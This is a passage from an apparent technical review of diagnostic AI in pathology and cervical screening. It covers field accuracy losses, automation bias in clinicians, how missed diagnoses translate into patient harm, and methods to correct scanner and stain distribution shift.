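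Hu, Mwanahamuntu and colleagues (2024), in *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images*, recruited 8,204 women at eight public clinics in Zambia. More than half had HIV. Nurses usually took three photographs of each woman's cervix with an inexpensive Samsung phone. The final analysis used 13,484 photographs of 5,188 women, all taken with the Galaxy A21s. The team kept each woman's photographs together when splitting the data, so no woman was in both the training and test sets.

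For cervical intraepithelial neoplasia of grade 2 or worse (CIN2+), automated visual evaluation (AVE) had an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 86%. *Performance of an artificial intelligence-based tool for cervical precancer screening*, by Phiri and Parham, reports a later trial at government clinics in Malawi, Rwanda, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe. In that trial, AVE had a sensitivity of 60.1% (55.5% to 64.5%) and a specificity of 81.9% (81.3% to 82.5%), so it missed about 40% of precancers, up from 15%.

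Both studies used photographs taken in working clinics, so the fall in performance was not simply a result of moving from clean images to field images. An earlier model from the development of AVE allows a closer comparison. Hu and colleagues write that it had a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 84% on photographs from Costa Rica, which a small team of highly trained nurses had taken with a fixed-focus film camera. But the Zambian study trained a new model, so the difference between its results and the Costa Rican ones doesn't isolate the effect of the camera either.

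### Possible reasons for the fall after Zambia

The two African studies probably used the same model or closely related ones. They share several researchers, Hu and colleagues analysed the A21s photographs to prepare for later trials on that phone, and Phiri and Parham describe their system as previously validated. The algorithm or operating threshold may still have differed.

Sensitivity and specificity both fell, so a different threshold can't be the whole explanation. Either the model was worse at distinguishing healthy women from those with precancer, or the two studies defined those groups differently.

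In a study in Zambia, nurses took biopsies only from women whose cervix looked abnormal on a magnified digital photograph. The study counted everyone else as healthy, including any woman with a precancer the nurses couldn't see. Automated visual evaluation (AVE) also relies on what is visible, so it would tend to miss the same precancers. The study would then count those misses as correct answers, a problem researchers call verification bias.

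Verification bias could account for the whole fall in sensitivity. Suppose the nurses can see 63 of every 100 precancers. AVE detects 85% of those, or about 54. It flags the other 37 at the same rate as healthy women, about 18%, which adds another 7. Its sensitivity would be about 60% if biopsies revealed all 100 precancers, but 85% if they revealed only the visible ones.

These proportions are invented, but Hu and colleagues provide some support for the explanation. They mention a follow-up study, then unpublished, that referred all HPV-positive women for tissue diagnosis. AVE's sensitivity was lower there because the biopsies found precancers in women whose cervix had looked normal. If this is the main explanation, the 85% was too high from the start, and AVE lost much less sensitivity in the field than it appeared to.

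It doesn't explain the lower specificity, however. If AVE flagged an unseen precancer in Zambia, the study would have counted it as a false alarm. Finding those precancers should therefore raise specificity, not lower it. Several other differences could have contributed to one or both falls:

- **Image selection.** Hu and colleagues excluded women without an in-focus photograph of the cervix, as judged by a person. In routine use, some pictures will be worse.
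- **Threshold selection.** They chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on the test results, which tends to make both look better.
- **Case mix.** Their data contained extra women with severe disease, because the team needed many examples for training. They adjusted the test results to resemble ordinary screening, but the accuracy then depended partly on that adjustment.
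- **Staff and surroundings.** The Zambian programme had 15 years of investment and experienced nurses. Lighting, the quality of the acid and the nurses' skill can differ elsewhere, as can infections and inflammation that change how the cervix looks.
- **The phone.** The model's AUC was 0.91 on photographs from the A21s but 0.79 on those from another Samsung phone, the Galaxy J8. A model trained on J8 photographs scored 0.83 on the A21s.

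The phone comparison is the most direct evidence that the camera can matter, because it used photographs from the same study and models of similar design. But most women were photographed with only one of the phones, so differences between the women could explain some of the drop.

To reach an AUC of 0.87 on the newer phone, the A21s, the team needed either 790 training images from that phone or 197 from it plus 1,041 from the older J8. The older images therefore reduced the need for new ones but didn't eliminate it. Manufacturers replace phone models every few years, so a screening programme would have to keep collecting labelled photographs.

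### AVE, visual inspection and HPV testing in the same trial

The five-country trial compared AVE with other screening tests, which is more useful to a clinic than comparing it with its own earlier score. The trial included 24,447 eligible women, 39.1% of whom had HIV. Of the 18,086 with a confirmed final status, 526 (2.9%) had CIN2+. The table applies the published results to 10,000 women, of whom 290 would have CIN2+ at the same rate.

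| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found, of 290 | False alarms | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 36.6% | 94.2% | 106 | 563 | 1.23 |
| AVE | 60.1% | 81.9% | 174 | 1,758 | 1.17 |
| VIA or AVE positive | 71.8% | 79.0% | 208 | 2,039 | 1.38 |
| HPV test | 90.4% | 80.1% | 262 | 1,932 | 2.15 |

AVE found 68 more cases than VIA, at the cost of about 1,200 more false alarms. A clinic could accept that exchange if follow-up is cheap and a missed precancer is much worse than a false alarm. But a test can find more disease just by calling more people positive, so the last column estimates how well each test separates diseased from healthy women. It uses the normal-distribution model from earlier:

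separation = Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity)

The result is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. By this estimate, AVE separated the groups no better than the nurses did. At a threshold that matched VIA's specificity of 94.2%, AVE's sensitivity would have been about 34%, close to VIA's 36.6%. The calculation is rough because it assumes that scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, but it suggests that much of AVE's higher sensitivity came from flagging more women rather than from recognising precancer better.

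A software threshold is still easier to change than the judgement of hundreds of nurses. AVE and the nurses also seem to have detected different cases. If all the sensitivities refer to the same women, VIA and AVE together found 71.8% of the precancers and AVE alone found 60.1%, so 11.7% were found only by the nurses. That is almost a third of all the precancers the nurses found. Replacing the nurses' inspection with AVE would miss those cases.

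For every 10,000 women, HPV testing found 54 more cases than the combination of AVE and VIA and raised about 100 fewer false alarms. But HPV tests cost too much for widespread use in most low-income countries, according to Hu and colleagues, and the Kenyan clinics struggled to obtain supplies.

The specificities in the table are probably too high, especially for HPV testing. HPV tests were positive in 31.5% of all 24,447 women, but the published sensitivity and specificity imply a rate of only about 22% among women with a confirmed final status. For AVE, the figures are 22.9% and 19%. Women with positive results were therefore more likely to lack a final diagnosis, and most of those undiagnosed positives would have been false alarms. With complete results, the specificity of HPV testing might have fallen further below that of AVE, although its higher sensitivity would still be a large advantage.

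### Photographs after an HPV test

The PAVE Consortium, an international research group, uses automated visual evaluation (AVE) only for women who test positive for HPV, where it helps show who most needs treatment. Women collect their own vaginal samples for the HPV test. Those who test negative need no photograph, so AVE can't miss disease in them.

*Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer* (De Sanjosé and the PAVE Consortium, 2026) presented results from 50,450 women aged 25 to 49 in Brazil, Cambodia, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Eswatini, Honduras, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania. The HPV test sorted positive samples into four groups by how often the virus types cause cancer. Staff then photographed the cervix with a purpose-built portable device and took a biopsy. An existing AVE model classified each picture as normal, indeterminate or severe.

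The outcome was CIN3+ (precancer of grade 3 or worse), which is stricter than CIN2+. Among HPV-positive women with complete data, 5.9% of those without known HIV had CIN3+, compared with 12.2% of those with HIV. Risk differed much more when women were grouped by both virus type and AVE result. CIN3+ was present in 1.8% of women with the least dangerous virus types and a normal AVE result, and in 42.6% of women with HIV who had the most dangerous type (HPV16) and a severe AVE result.

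The difference can't be attributed to AVE alone, because the two groups also differed in virus type and HIV status. To measure AVE's contribution, researchers would have to compare normal and severe AVE results among women with the same HIV status and virus type. The consortium reports that AVE predicted risk independently of virus type, but the conference summary gives no sensitivity or specificity for AVE alone, so its results can't be compared with the 60.1% and 81.9% from the five-country trial.

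Missing data are a concern here too. HPV prevalence was 27% in women without known HIV and 36.1% in women with it. If all 50,450 women had HPV results, at least 13,600 would have been positive, but the analysis included only 7,535. If the others missed their examination for reasons related to their health, the risk estimates for each group could be wrong.

AVE may work better as a second step than as the only screening test, but ranking HPV-positive women is harder for the model. In Zambia, its AUC was 0.87 among HPV-positive women, compared with 0.91 for general screening. *Design of the HPV-automated visual evaluation (PAVE) study* reports that the first phase did not use AVE results to decide treatment, so the PAVE results show which women were at higher risk but not what happens when clinics act on that information.

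## Whether lower accuracy means harm to patients

A wrong output harms a patient only if nobody corrects it, it changes the patient's care, and the change worsens the outcome. A model can therefore lose accuracy without hurting anyone, but even a small loss can seriously harm patients in a clinic where treatment follows directly from the output.

### The misses that nobody corrects

A simple formula covers the first two steps, for a clinic that acts on every output unless someone corrects it:

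extra uncorrected misses = N × π × (Se_ref − Se_field) × (1 − c)

N is the number of people tested, π is the prevalence, Se_ref and Se_field are the model's sensitivity on reference images and field images, and c is the share of the model's misses that someone corrects.

In the earlier example of a camera that lowers every score, 300 of 10,000 people have the disease and sensitivity falls from 95% to 74%, which adds 63 missed cases before any correction. The table shows how many of these remain under four arrangements. All the inputs are illustrative, including the assumption that an expert who reads a missed slide recognises the disease 80% of the time.

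| Who checks the model | Share of misses corrected | Extra uncorrected misses |
|---|---|---|
| An expert reads every slide | 80% | 13 |
| An expert reads flagged slides and a random 10% of the rest | 8% | 58 |
| An expert reads only flagged slides | 0% | 63 |
| Nobody | 0% | 63 |

An expert who reads only the slides the model flags can correct its false positives but never sees its false negatives. In the Kenyan Pap smear study, this arrangement would have spared experts most of the reading but left every false negative uncorrected.

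The formula also assumes that the expert corrects the same share of misses on reference and field images. That share may fall if the expert has to work from the same poor photograph as the model. Suppose it is 80% on reference images and 60% on field images. The expert then leaves 3 of the 15 reference misses and about 31 of the 78 field misses uncorrected, an increase of about 28 rather than 13.

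### Whether pathologists catch the model's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. In each round, they had ten seconds per patch for half of the patches.

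This experiment is especially relevant because distribution shift caused the AI's mistakes. The AI was trained on one collection of breast cancer images, and most of the test patches came from two other collections, one of which contained bowel cancer images. It was accurate on about half the patches and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one type of DNA test requires. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may run the test on too little tumour and miss a mutation that should guide treatment. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side in agreement with it. In 29 others, an expert corrected an error by following the AI's advice.

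The 7% figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 patches, for example, the experts would have seen wrong advice 140 times, and 38 reversals would be 27% of those. But no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency between two readings.

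The AI still made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when harmful switches at a clinically important threshold outnumber helpful ones.

The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own (0.44 against 0.55 in a statistical model). An expert who would have said 20% alone might therefore say about 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%, and cross the threshold. Time pressure made harmful switches worse, raising their mean error from 19.4 to 27.8 points, but did not make them more frequent. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. A clinic with a heavy workload and few experienced staff might therefore be more vulnerable than this group.

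*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI advice would lead pathologists to miss cancer. Eight pathologists read 115 throat biopsies, mostly from the larynx, with and without an AI that sorted the biopsies into four grades, from normal to invasive carcinoma. Overall, the AI raised the pathologists' sensitivity for carcinoma from 82.7% to 88.8%, so they missed 35 of 312 carcinoma readings instead of about 54.

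The AI's own sensitivity of 84.6% implies that it missed six of the 39 carcinomas. Comparing the pathologists' results on those six with their results on the other 33 shows how much they depended on the AI being right.

| | AI recognised the carcinoma | AI missed the carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 33 | 6 |
| Assisted readings by eight pathologists | 264 | 48 |
| Carcinomas the pathologists missed | 16 (6%) | 19 (40%) |

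The AI did not cause all 19 of those misses. The six slides were hard to read, some because the tissue was crushed or had been cut at a misleading angle. But in five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had recognised the carcinoma when working alone. The AI had marked its confidence as low on all six slides, yet less experienced pathologists still followed it and diagnosed normal or mildly abnormal tissue. Specialists tended to make less serious errors.

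These rates allow a rough estimate of how bad an AI would have to become before it made these pathologists worse. If s is the AI's sensitivity, then

assisted sensitivity = 0.94 × s + 0.60 × (1 − s)

This equals the unaided 82.7% when s is about 67%. Below that, the pathologists would find more carcinomas without the AI. The estimate assumes that they would still correct 60% of the AI's misses, which may not hold on different images. They might correct more if the AI failed because of mild blur, which affects people less than it affects models, and fewer if the tissue had decayed before fixation.

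In radiology experiments, the effect of wrong AI advice on readers' accuracy has varied widely. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a much smaller effect when people interpreting X-rays gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The two tasks differed in other ways, so answering first may explain only part of the gap.

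### Whether a changed diagnosis changes care

The best prospective evidence comes from three English hospitals that introduced Paige Prostate, a commercial AI system. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,613 biopsy cases. Pathologists reported 1,049 of them with the AI's help. The research team included staff of Paige, the system's maker.

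At two of the hospitals, pathologists recorded their own diagnosis in 386 cases before seeing the AI's output. Under the study's rules, certain disagreements over diagnosis or grade required a second pathologist's opinion. The final report changed in 21 cases (5.4%), and in five (1.3%) the change could have affected treatment. Nineteen of the changes concerned the cancer's grade. The final grade matched the AI's in only nine of those cases, and in two the AI suggested a higher grade but the second pathologist chose a lower one. Disagreement with the AI was often useful because it prompted another look, even when the AI was wrong.

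One of the five patients had his prostate removed after the review raised his cancer's grade, which ruled out monitoring. Another man's diagnosis changed from benign to low-grade cancer, and he began regular monitoring. It isn't clear that either man will live longer or better as a result. Matzko and colleagues caution that detecting a lesion does not necessarily improve the patient's prognosis.

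The second man's case also shows how an AI can change a pathologist's behaviour before it gives any advice. The pathologist had already seen the suspicious spot and considered ordering an extra stain, but waited for the AI's review. The AI flagged the spot. If it hadn't, the pathologist might have skipped a check they would otherwise have made.

Browning and colleagues also compared cases from before the AI's introduction with later cases in which pathologists could consult it at any time. The share of cases with orders for extra stains fell at all three hospitals, from 38.9% to 24.1% at the first. The average time to a report fell by about 30 hours at that hospital but did not change significantly at the other two. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to these results.

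These results can't rule out cancers that both the AI and the pathologist missed, because the researchers compared the AI's results with the final diagnosis, which pathologists made with its output available. At the first hospital, the AI's specificity was 59.0% when pathologists had to record their own diagnosis first and 89.6% when they could see its output throughout. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the small number of benign cases, but pathologists are also more likely to agree with the AI when they can see its output.

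Bani cites another system, already in clinical use, that looks for breast cancer in lymph nodes. It reduced the use of extra stains without missing any metastases. In both examples, specialists worked with professional scans. If correct advice changes treatment for about one patient in 80 under those conditions, wrong advice may also rarely change it. This reasoning does not apply to a clinic where the model's output is the diagnosis.

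### Whether a missed diagnosis causes harm

*Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined what would have happened to patients if nobody had corrected a model's misses. The model, IGUANA, sorts slides of colon and rectal biopsies into normal and abnormal. Slides it calls normal are meant to be reported automatically, without a pathologist's review.

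IGUANA missed abnormalities on 220 of 5,054 slides, affecting 7.9% of the 2,080 patients. Doctors could review all the biopsies for 129 of the affected patients. Using a harm scale from the Royal College of Pathologists, they judged that the misses would have caused no harm to 114 of them (88%), minimal harm to ten, minor harm to three, moderate harm to one and major harm to one. The most serious miss was an unusual-looking cancer.

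Other biopsies from the same patient often revealed the disease that the model had missed. In other cases, the missed finding was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed, or the patient was already receiving the right treatment. When the reviewers assumed that each missed slide was the patient's only one, they judged that 57.1% of the misses would have caused some harm. Evans and colleagues think this figure is too high for colon biopsies, which usually come in sets. It may be more accurate for a clinic that takes one Pap smear from each woman.

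The last steps greatly affect how many patients are harmed. If 12% of the 63 extra misses in the earlier example caused harm, about eight people would be harmed, compared with about 36 if 57% did. These rates are for colon disease and would differ for other conditions.

Distribution shift could also weaken the protection of having several biopsies. Reviewers rated only six of the 218 slides IGUANA missed as poor quality, and many showed small or subtle abnormalities. A faulty stain or a new camera, however, could affect every slide from a patient, so the model might miss the disease on all of them. In the IGUANA review, other biopsies protected up to 40 patients. Without that protection, as many as 55 of the 129 patients might have come to some harm, instead of 15.

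The harm in this review was hypothetical, because pathologists had already diagnosed these patients correctly and the reviewers estimated what a miss would have done. They counted one major harm among 129 patients, so the true rate of major harm could plausibly be as high as 4%.

Most human errors also leave care unchanged. Evans and Snead (2024), in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, cite a study of prostate biopsies from 3,251 patients in which a second look found 87 errors. Correcting them would definitely have changed care in 15 cases and possibly in another 17. They also describe work in which clinicians noticed that a pathology result did not fit the patient and intervened before it caused harm. Clinicians can do this only if they have other information, such as a scan or clear symptoms. Most people screened have no symptoms, so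 a false negative looks like any other normal result.

### Harm without a wrong diagnosis

A model can harm patients without misdiagnosing them. Rejecting a blurred image avoids an unreliable diagnosis, but the patient may have to return to the clinic or travel to a hospital.

An older example from outside pathology shows how often an AI system can reject images taken in clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) examined Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, often in rooms too bright for good pictures. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Patients without a usable image had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the trip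 to be a burden.

An accuracy score leaves out patients whose images the system rejects. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that affects 3% of them. The system rejects the images of 2,100 people, and 30% of those people never return. About 19 people with the disease would then go untested, although the system has made no diagnostic error. The Kenyan study's accuracy figures also left out women with inadequate smears.

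False alarms can cause harm too. The camera described earlier, which raises every score, would flag 3,104 more healthy people in 10,000 than the original camera. If follow-up means a journey and a biopsy, these people would lose wages and undergo an unnecessary procedure. In a programme that treats people on the day of the test, some would receive treatment for a disease they don't have.

### Why recalls and incident reports reveal so little

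In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

Those recalls involve errors that someone noticed and traced to the device. Such errors are easier to catch when a device gives an impossible measurement or fails the same way every time. A missed cancer usually looks like a correct negative result until symptoms appear, perhaps years later and at another hospital. Someone would then have to find the old slide, re-examine it and discover that software had read it. If a pathologist signed the report, the miss may look like human error. It may also not be seen as a fault, since no manufacturer claims its model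 finds every case.

American records also cover few of the relevant systems. Few pathology tools are authorised in the United States, and Matzko and colleagues note that hospitals did not need authorisation for tools they developed themselves. A model that researchers built for a clinic in Kenya or Tanzania would not normally appear in the records either. The lack of reports about missed cancers is therefore not evidence that these models are safe.

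No study has directly estimated how much harm a given loss of accuracy causes, because none of the device comparisons and field trials described earlier linked a measured change in the images to what later happened to patients. Evans and Snead describe a six-level scale for evaluating diagnostic AI, in which accuracy is level two, effects on treatment decisions are level four, and effects on patients' health are level five. Most pathology studies measure accuracy. Browning and colleagues measured effects on treatment decisions but did not try to measure effects on health. The formula above therefore has to combine evidence from different settings.

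### Compared with which alternative?

One view is that a substantial drop in accuracy is reason enough not to use a model. Its supporters can point out that a clinic can measure the drop within weeks, while the resulting deaths may take years to appear and may never be traced to the software. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that human reviewers will miss some of the model's errors. On this view, a clinic that waits for proof of harm exposes patients to that harm while it waits.

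The opposing view is that AI in a clinic with no pathologist should not be held to the accuracy of a well-equipped hospital. Pathologists also make mistakes. Evans and Snead cite a review of 116 studies in which a second reading differed from the first in a median of 18.3% of cases, and seriously in 5.9%. Evans and colleagues argue that IGUANA may be more suitable for use than its error rate suggests, because few of its misses would have harmed anyone. Browning and colleagues expect that AI could improve diagnosis more in places with fewer specialists, although their own study included no such places.

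Which view is right for a particular clinic depends on what would happen without the model and on how many patients receive treatment. The table uses the same 10,000 people, 300 of whom have the disease, and invented figures for the share of patients treated.

| Arrangement | Cases found | Share of those treated | People with the disease treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant laboratory with 95% sensitivity | 285 | 50% | 143 |
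| Local model with 74% sensitivity, treatment the same day | 222 | 80% | 178 |
| Local model with 74% sensitivity, treatment at a distant hospital | 222 | 50% | 111 |
| No test | 0 | n/a | 0 |

The local model misses 63 more cases than the laboratory, but more people receive treatment if it allows the clinic to treat them before they go home. If they still have to travel for treatment, the model's lower sensitivity leaves 32 fewer people treated than with the laboratory. If no treatment is available, even a perfect test can't prevent the disease from progressing, and the model's false alarms still cause worry and expense.

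Comparing the model with no test also makes it look better than it is, because a negative result can affect a patient's later care. If the model misses precancer in a woman who feels healthy, she is in much the same position as if she had never been screened, unless the result persuades her to skip a later test. A woman with a lump in her breast could be harmed more, because the clinic might have sent her to a hospital if it had no model, and a false negative could stop that referral.

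## Reducing the gap and checking a system where it will be used

Developers can try to recover lost accuracy by correcting the image before a model processes it, by adjusting the features the model computes, or by training on images from the clinic. Most tests of these methods measure how similar two images or feature vectors become, and few measure whether diagnoses improve. A clinic that uses any of these methods still needs to test the system on its own patients and have a way to pass unreadable images to a person.

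### Correcting colour

Colour calibration corrects the camera. An operator photographs a target with known colours, and software finds the adjustment that brings the recorded values closest to the true ones. If the recorded values are proportional to the light received, a simple version multiplies each pixel by a 3 × 3 matrix M:

corrected (R, G, B) = M × recorded (R, G, B)

The matrix can adjust the strength of each channel and subtract light that leaks from one channel into another, such as red into green. It stays valid only while the lamp, exposure and white balance stay the same, so someone using a phone would have to lock its camera settings. Calibration does not remove staining differences, because those are real colour differences on the slide.

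Retraining with varied colours recovered most of the performance the thyroid model lost on phone images. Because retraining didn't change the camera, this result doesn't show how much calibration would have helped.

Stain normalisation deals with the dyes. The widely used Macenko method starts from the light that the tissue absorbs. If I₀ is the light entering the tissue and I is the light that passes through, the absorbance in each colour channel is

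D = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

The absorbances of the two dyes add, so D is the amount of haematoxylin times its colour plus the amount of eosin times its colour. Software estimates the two dye colours from the image, calculates the amount of each dye in every pixel, and rebuilds the image with the dye colours and typical dye amounts of a reference slide. Suppose a nucleus lets through 25% of red light, which is an absorbance of 0.60. If the reference slide has 25% more haematoxylin, the software raises the absorbance to 0.75, and the rebuilt nucleus lets through 18%.

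This assumes that the two images show similar tissue. An inflamed area packed with nuclei contains more haematoxylin than the reference for a biological reason, and normalisation would wrongly make its nuclei paler. The risk is greater for a phone photograph, which covers a millimetre or less, than for a whole slide of mixed tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* also points out that normalisation can suppress colours that matter for diagnosis and doesn't correct differences in optics, resolution or compression. Consistent with this, Howard and colleagues found that networks could still identify the hospital after colour correction. Matzko and colleagues suggest that better foundation models may make normalisation obsolete, and some developers already leave it out.

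### Enhancing phone images

Enhancement is meant to turn a phone picture into the one a better microscope would have taken. Rivenson, Ceylan Koydemir and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning enhanced mobile-phone microscopy*, photographed the same samples with a phone microscope and with a benchtop microscope that had a 0.75 NA lens. They aligned the pictures, cut them into matching squares and trained a neural network to predict the benchtop square from the phone square. Each input square was 60 pixels wide and each output square was 150, so the network had to produce more than six pixels for each one the phone recorded.

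Separate networks trained for lung tissue, Pap smears and blood smears reduced the average colour error on new samples by a factor of 4 to 11. A network trained on compressed pictures did almost as well with files less than a twentieth of the size, which would help a clinic with a slow connection. On Pap smears, the enhanced pictures stayed sharp over a greater depth than the benchtop ones.

Rivenson and colleagues measured how closely the network's output matched the benchtop image in colour and structure, but not whether anyone would reach the same diagnosis from both. They describe the output as the statistically most likely benchtop image, given the phone image. Suppose that, among training nuclei that look the same when blurred, 95% have a normal texture and 5% an abnormal one. A network that minimises its average error will produce a mostly normal texture for all of them, including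 the abnormal ones. An image with one such error among hundreds of nuclei would still score well for similarity.

An image enhanced by a neural network can look more trustworthy than the original phone photograph while containing less evidence of disease. To check for this, researchers would have to compare diagnoses made from enhanced images and from benchtop microscope images of the same slides, and include diseases absent from the network's training data. A clinic that uses enhancement should also keep the original photographs so that a pathologist can see what the phone recorded.

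### Removing the hospital from the features

Other methods leave the image alone and adjust the feature vector. Adversarial training tries to remove whatever identifies the hospital. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small trainable layer to each of 11 existing networks, most of them pathology foundation models. One classifier used the layer's output to predict the type of breast cancer, and another used it to predict the hospital. Training improved both classifiers, but it adjusted the layer in the direction that made the hospital harder to predict. In effect, the layer minimised

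disease error − λ × hospital error

where λ sets how much weight the method puts on hiding the hospital. The data came from 80 TCGA slides, 20 from each of four hospitals.

| Model | Hospital accuracy, before | Hospital accuracy, after | Cancer-type accuracy, before | Cancer-type accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 78% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Virchow | 71% | 18% | 91% | 91% |
| Phikon-v2 | 92% | 48% | 87% | 86% |

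Guessing among four equally common hospitals would be right 25% of the time, so the method hid the hospital almost completely for UNI and Virchow but only partly for Phikon-v2. Cancer-type accuracy did not rise, but the test was unlikely to show a benefit. All four hospitals supplied both training and validation slides, so no classifier was tested on an unfamiliar hospital. Zhang also kept only the patches that another model, CONCH, had confidently assigned to the right cancer type. These 4,029 of 40,000 patches were probably the easiest to classify.

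*Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a later version of the method maintains or improves disease classification, particularly on data from outside the training domain.

Adversarial training is risky when the hospital predicts the disease. In the earlier example of Hospitals A and B, the diagnosis alone was enough to guess the hospital correctly 90% of the time. Any features that identify cancer in such a collection also help identify the hospital, so the method would push the model to discard evidence of cancer. Zhang avoided much of this problem by balancing the disease classes and hospitals. A developer who combined public cancer slides with phone images from a clinic that sees mostly inflammation would have to do the same.

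### Training on paired scans

If the same tissue has gone through several scanners, a developer can train a model to give all the scans similar features. ScanGen, the method in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, adds a small network after the foundation model and trains it with two opposing terms:

loss = (1 − α) × d(same tissue, different scanners)² + α × max(0, r − d(different tissue, same scanner))²

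Here, d is the distance between two feature vectors. The first term pulls together the features of scans of the same specimen. The second pushes apart the features of different specimens scanned on the same scanner until they are at least r apart. Without it, the network could minimize the first term by giving every slide the same features. The weight α was between 0.12 and 0.21.

The team trained this part on 54 lung cancer specimens, each scanned on six devices, while also training the network to predict EGFR mutations from 1,144 public slides. On 224 other specimens, they measured how much the predictions varied between scanners, relative to their average. The variation fell by 69% for Phikon but only 8% for Prov-GigaPath. The AUC rose by 0.011 to 0.034 for all five foundation models when the team combined patches in the simplest way. With one of the more advanced methods, it fell from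 0.834 to 0.828.

The measure of variation divides the spread of a specimen's raw outputs by their average, so a network could improve its result by moving its outputs away from zero, without making the scanners agree any better. For example, outputs of 0.1 and 0.3 give a value of 0.5, while outputs of 2.1 and 2.3 give about 0.05, even though both pairs differ by 0.2.

ScanGen worked better when the training scanners were more varied. Training on three types reduced variation across all six test scanners by 27%, and the gain levelled off at five types. Pairs of similar scanners from one manufacturer helped least. This suggests that a developer who wants a model to work on phone images should include phones of several makes in the paired set.

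SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, changes the foundation model itself, so the adapted model can be used for many tasks. It trains on PLISM, a public collection that covers 46 types of human tissue and 13 versions of the H&E stain, with images from seven scanners and six smartphones, but it uses only the scanner images. In each training step, the model receives a patch from one combination of stain and scanner and has to find the patch showing the same spot among 900 from another combination. Because all 900 share a stain and a scanner, the model has to rely on the tissue to tell them apart. The method trains only small added components, equal to less than 5% of the model's size, and needs no diagnoses.

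The team tested the adapted models on two scanners and three stains not used in training. Across scanners, the models found the matching patch among 256 candidates at least 99% of the time, up from 75–98% before adaptation. Across stains, they found it 88–93% of the time, up from 56–83%. The average AUC over 38 slide classification tasks also rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038. These gains are better evidence than the increase in the robustness index, because the team used that index to choose which version of each model to keep.

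SPECTRA also made some results worse. On one collection of TCGA patches, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The models may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their scores or useful information about the tissue, and the experiment can't show which. Part of the problem may be that images with different stains came from neighbouring sections, which don't contain exactly the same cells. Training the models to treat these images as identical could teach them to ignore small but real differences.

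The fine-tuning in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, by the company Waiv, also had mixed results. It raised Phikon-v2's robustness index on Camelyon from 0.02 to 0.70, although the training used no data from the Camelyon hospitals. Phikon's rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Waiv reports no trade-off with performance, but in its own results calibration worsened for five of the ten models. The company has released two of the adapted models. According to the SPECTRA team, Waiv had not disclosed its training data or method by September 2026, so other developers can't apply the procedure to other models.

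Developers who have no paired scans can train an adapter on ordinary images altered with strong random changes. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* and found fewer signs of the source dataset in the features. They conclude only that the features may be more robust.

### Correction from a single slide

A clinic with only one scanner can't rescan its slides on another. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) introduces SLIDERULER, a method that needs paired scans only during development. To correct one region of a new slide, it compares the slide's other regions with similar-looking tissue from a reference scanner. The typical difference between them is an estimate of how the new scanner has changed the features. A formula fitted on the paired scans converts this estimate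 into a correction for the region, which the software then subtracts.

Hou and Huang tested the method on SCORPION, which includes ten regions from each slide. The method reduced the distance between features from different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%. To find out how much the slide itself contributed, they repeated the correction using regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner. The slide's own regions accounted for only 6.3% to 8.9% of the reduction, or roughly 1% to 3% of the original distance. For one of the two foundation models, a simpler correction that ignored the other regions reduced this distance more than the method did.

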